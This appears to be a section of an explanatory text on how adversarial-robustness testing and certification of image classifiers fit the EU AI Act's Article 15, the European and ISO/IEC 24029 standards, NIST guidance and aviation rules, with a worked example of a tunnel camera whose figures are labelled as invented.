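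## Certification under law and technical standards

A certificate in the sense used so far is a theorem about one image, whereas a legal body that certifies a camera system decides that the whole product meets a set of requirements. Neither kind of certification implies the other. A proof that no change within 2/255 alters one picture's label doesn't cover the product's manual, its operators or most of the pictures it will receive, and an authority can approve a system without any certified images. The legal procedure is conformity assessment, in which the manufacturer or an independent body checks a product against legal requirements or a technical standard.

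### What Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, and mostly on their providers, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under their own name. Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their life. Providers must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this.

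The law deals with adversarial examples in its paragraph on cybersecurity, separately from robustness. The robustness paragraph concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup systems as one remedy. The cybersecurity paragraph requires systems to withstand outsiders who try to change their output by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. A provider who tests a camera only in fog and poor light has therefore covered robustness in the law's sense, but not what researchers call adversarial robustness.

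Article 15 of the EU AI Act instructs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it contains no perturbation limit, minimum score or list of attacks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions that the standards and benchmarks would have to correct.

### Who assesses the system, and from when

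The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new deadline for those systems is 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses this deadline covers. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the deadline is 2 August 2028.

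Article 43 of the Act specifies who carries out the assessment. Some systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products, while others need only the provider's own assessment. The table shows how the rules apply to five hypothetical products.

| Product | Status under the Act | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that closes a tunnel lane when it sees an obstacle | High-risk (safety of road traffic) | The provider |
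| Face recognition that picks people out of a crowd | High-risk (biometrics) | The provider, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Skin-cancer classifier sold as a medical device | High-risk if medical-device law requires outside assessment | A notified body, under medical-device law |
| Face login that only confirms one user's identity | Normally not high-risk | Nobody, under Article 15 |
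| Obstacle detector in an aircraft | Left to aviation law | The aviation authority |

Providers of face recognition cannot assess their own systems until recognised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover the requirements. The maker of the tunnel camera, by contrast, can sell it without showing the tests to any outsider, although authorities may demand the documentation later.

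### The European standards

The EU leaves the technical detail to two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a published standard accurately reflects the law, then submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. The standard has legal effect only once it is referenced there. A product that follows it then has a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence against it.

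Few of the standards for the AI Act are ready. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), published in Luxembourg and dated July, lists the quality management standard, EN 18286, as published and those on cybersecurity, computer vision and conformity assessment as drafts. The work on robustness is further behind. In December 2025 the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), expected a single draft on accuracy and robustness to become the basis for assessing both. The committee has since separated the two subjects, and the *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness project.

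CEN and CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, is the most important document for adversarial examples. It went out for comment in May 2026 and is due to be published in January 2027. Providers would assess the system's circumstances, weaknesses, threats and risks, then choose measures and test them. The draft has clauses on selecting relevant attacks, on what to assume about the attacker's knowledge and on acceptance criteria, which are the main parts of a testable claim. It aims to supply "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, but it also lets providers replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another if they justify the choice in writing. Allowing a substitute is sensible for formal verification of a very large network, but would be hard to justify for exact gradients through a diffusion purifier, which testers can now compute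 on one graphics processor.

Rushing the standards could leave gaps in their first editions. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have temporarily allowed AI standards to skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well. Comments on a standard that skips the vote are held for its next version. If the cybersecurity draft takes this route, a weakness that reviewers find in its testing clauses could remain in the published standard.

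### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

An international series, ISO/IEC 24029, deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from ISO (2021), surveys the methods. Part 2, from ISO (2023), covers formal methods, the family to which neural-network verifiers belong. The user describes the network as a mathematical function, writes down the requirement and runs a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. For a classifier, the recommended requirement is stability:

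label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ in a stated domain.

The user has to define the domain and the expected property. Answering a closed question (does the label hold for every change up to 2/255?) gives certified accuracy at a fixed radius. Answering an open question (how far does the label hold?) gives a radius for each image.

Part 2 acknowledges that a proof around one test image does not extend to other images, but it also says that a stability criterion should hold over a whole domain, not just for a set of examples. Its global properties suit networks with a few meaningful inputs, such as those used to avoid aircraft collisions. Nobody can specify the set of all pictures of a blocked tunnel, so a provider of an image classifier can prove only local properties and must estimate from a sample how often they hold.

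Part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO still listed it as a draft in June 2026, with voting closed. Under the draft from ISO (2025), the provider names the perturbations the system should withstand, sets a threshold, justifies it in the documentation and then tests on representative data. One of the permitted measures is the drop in performance:

drop = accuracy on ordinary images − accuracy under the perturbation.

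The system counts as robust if the drop in accuracy is smaller than the threshold. This rule can favour the wrong network, since a classifier that gave every image the same label would have no drop at all. Of the two CIFAR-10 networks that Melis and colleagues compared, the adversarially trained one lost 31.6 points under AutoAttack and the one trained for certification lost 17.0. With a threshold of 20 points, only the second would pass, although it labels fewer attacked images correctly. The second network may still be preferable because far more of its images are certified, but the drop in accuracy does not measure that.

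For adversarial examples, the draft suggests measuring the error rate at a fixed maximum perturbation, and lists the fast gradient sign method and PGD among the possible attacks. The choice of attack can change the result. The network of Mądry and colleagues would pass a 50% threshold under a one-step attack but fail it under twenty steps of PGD. The draft also treats confident predictions as a sign of robustness, which is unreliable here because classifiers often assign wrong labels to adversarial examples with very high confidence.

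Its rules for the rest of a system's life are more useful. Providers should retest the network if they move it to other hardware or change its numerical precision, and they must keep checking it on data from actual use. Such changes also affect certificates, because proofs for the original weights no longer apply if an engineer rounds those weights to eight bits to fit a camera's chip.

In a worked example from AESIA's non-binding guide, a provider tests the robustness of its software for detecting false reports by changing 5% of the words at random. Such a test can fail to account for attackers, because random changes are a poor substitute for changes chosen by an attacker, as the first experiments on handwritten digits showed.

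### NIST and the aviation regulators

The US standards agency NIST offers definitions rather than requirements. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks and defences to give future standards and practice guides a common language. The report describes adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the most resilient defences against adversarial examples, but says that all of them reduce accuracy or add computing time. It describes resisting attacks without losing accuracy as an open problem. A provider can use the taxonomy to check that a list of threats is complete, but not to show that a product is secure.

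Aviation has its own certification route. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's high-risk requirements. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover AI that assists or teams with people, and leave generative AI and reinforcement learning for later. EASA planned a second proposal to build this general framework into the rules for each field of aviation. In earlier guidance on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which a model will operate and to verify that it stays stable across them. The US regulator, the FAA, published a roadmap in 2024 that distinguishes models fixed before use from those that keep learning in service.

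### One camera through an assessment

Suppose a company sells the tunnel camera from the table. Its classifier labels each picture of a lane "clear" or "blocked", and a lane labelled "blocked" closes automatically. The company tests the classifier on 1,000 pictures, half of which show an obstacle. All the figures are invented.

| Test | Correct labels | Place in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 96% | Declared accuracy |
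| Simulated fog and dirt on the lens | 91% | Robustness to faults and conditions |
| Ordinary PGD at 2/255 | 74% | Preliminary result on adversarial examples |
| Attack designed for this system, at 2/255 | 61% | Upper bound on true robustness |
| Certified at 2/255 | 38% | Lower bound on true robustness |
| Printed pattern covering up to 5% of the picture | 52% | Upper bound for a physical attack |

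The file should also record the origin of any pre-trained weights, since the Act lists poisoned components among the threats. If the draft ISO rule's threshold is set at 25 points, the camera passes under ordinary PGD, where the drop is 22 points, but fails under the attack designed for the camera, where the drop is 35. An accurate file would include both results and give the true robust accuracy on these pictures as between 38% and 61%.

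Even a perfectly measured score would not settle the main decisions. The 61% score means that 390 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. If 350 of those are clear lanes labelled "blocked" and 40 are blocked lanes labelled "clear", an attacker can easily cause traffic jams but can hide an obstacle in only 8% of cases. If the two numbers were swapped, the score would still be 61%, but the attacker could hide 70% of obstacles.

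The company must also judge which attacker is realistic. Someone who can change pixel values by 2/255 has probably broken into the video link, and could replace the whole picture. Authenticating the link would then do more for safety than a better classifier. An attacker can print a pattern on a lorry's tarpaulin without breaking into anything, but the certificates at 2/255 do not cover this attack.

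Other safeguards in the tunnel, such as a radar that also detects stopped vehicles or an operator who watches the screen, might make a weak classifier acceptable, and Article 15 explicitly allows backup and fail-safe plans. The company alone would decide what risk of missed obstacles road users should accept after all these measures, because the tunnel camera needs no notified body.

The *Article 15* page from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, lists yes-or-no items such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A report showing 5% robust accuracy would satisfy that item as well as one showing 95%, so the checklist does not replace a judgement about whether the classifier is robust enough.

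### Whether to fix a number

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold and does not require adaptive attacks. Part 2 of the ISO series leaves the choice of domain to the user. The draft of Part 3 requires a threshold but lets the provider choose it, and does not require an attack designed against the defence. It also allows a provider who set no threshold at the outset to define one later based on a baseline measurement, which makes it easy to choose a threshold that the system already meets. The European cybersecurity draft, which has clauses on attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria, is the most likely to include a stricter requirement, and its wording can still change.

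A fixed number would stop providers from setting their own pass mark. It would also let buyers compare products and make two notified bodies more likely to reach the same decision about the same system.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues instead that robustness depends on which performance should stay stable, which perturbations the system must withstand and where it operates, rather than being a fixed property of the system. For the tunnel camera, for example, a threshold at 2/255 would direct the company's effort to the less plausible attack. The required accuracy is also hard to set. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, requiring 90% robust accuracy would exclude every model on RobustBench, while requiring 50% would admit systems that fail on half of all images under attack.

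Thresholds based on attacks also go out of date. DiffPure would have passed a threshold of 60% accuracy under attack at 8/255 in 2022, when its designers reported 70.64%, but failed a year later, when a better attack reduced this to 46.84%. A threshold for certified accuracy would not have this problem, but at 8/255 it would push providers towards networks that mislabel over 40% of ordinary pictures.

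*Lost in Vagueness* proposes layered standards that would add requirements for particular contexts to the general ones. Numerical requirements make most sense in the context-specific layers, where the camera, the attacker and the consequences of each error are known. The general layer could instead require a stated threat model, a minimum effort in attacking the defence, and an attack designed specifically for it.

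Requiring an adaptive attack would help only if the tester were competent and independent. Most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already passed adaptive tests by their own designers. A provider that assesses its own product has the same incentive to stop at a weak attack. For systems like the tunnel camera, the Act doesn't require anyone else to test the product before sale.
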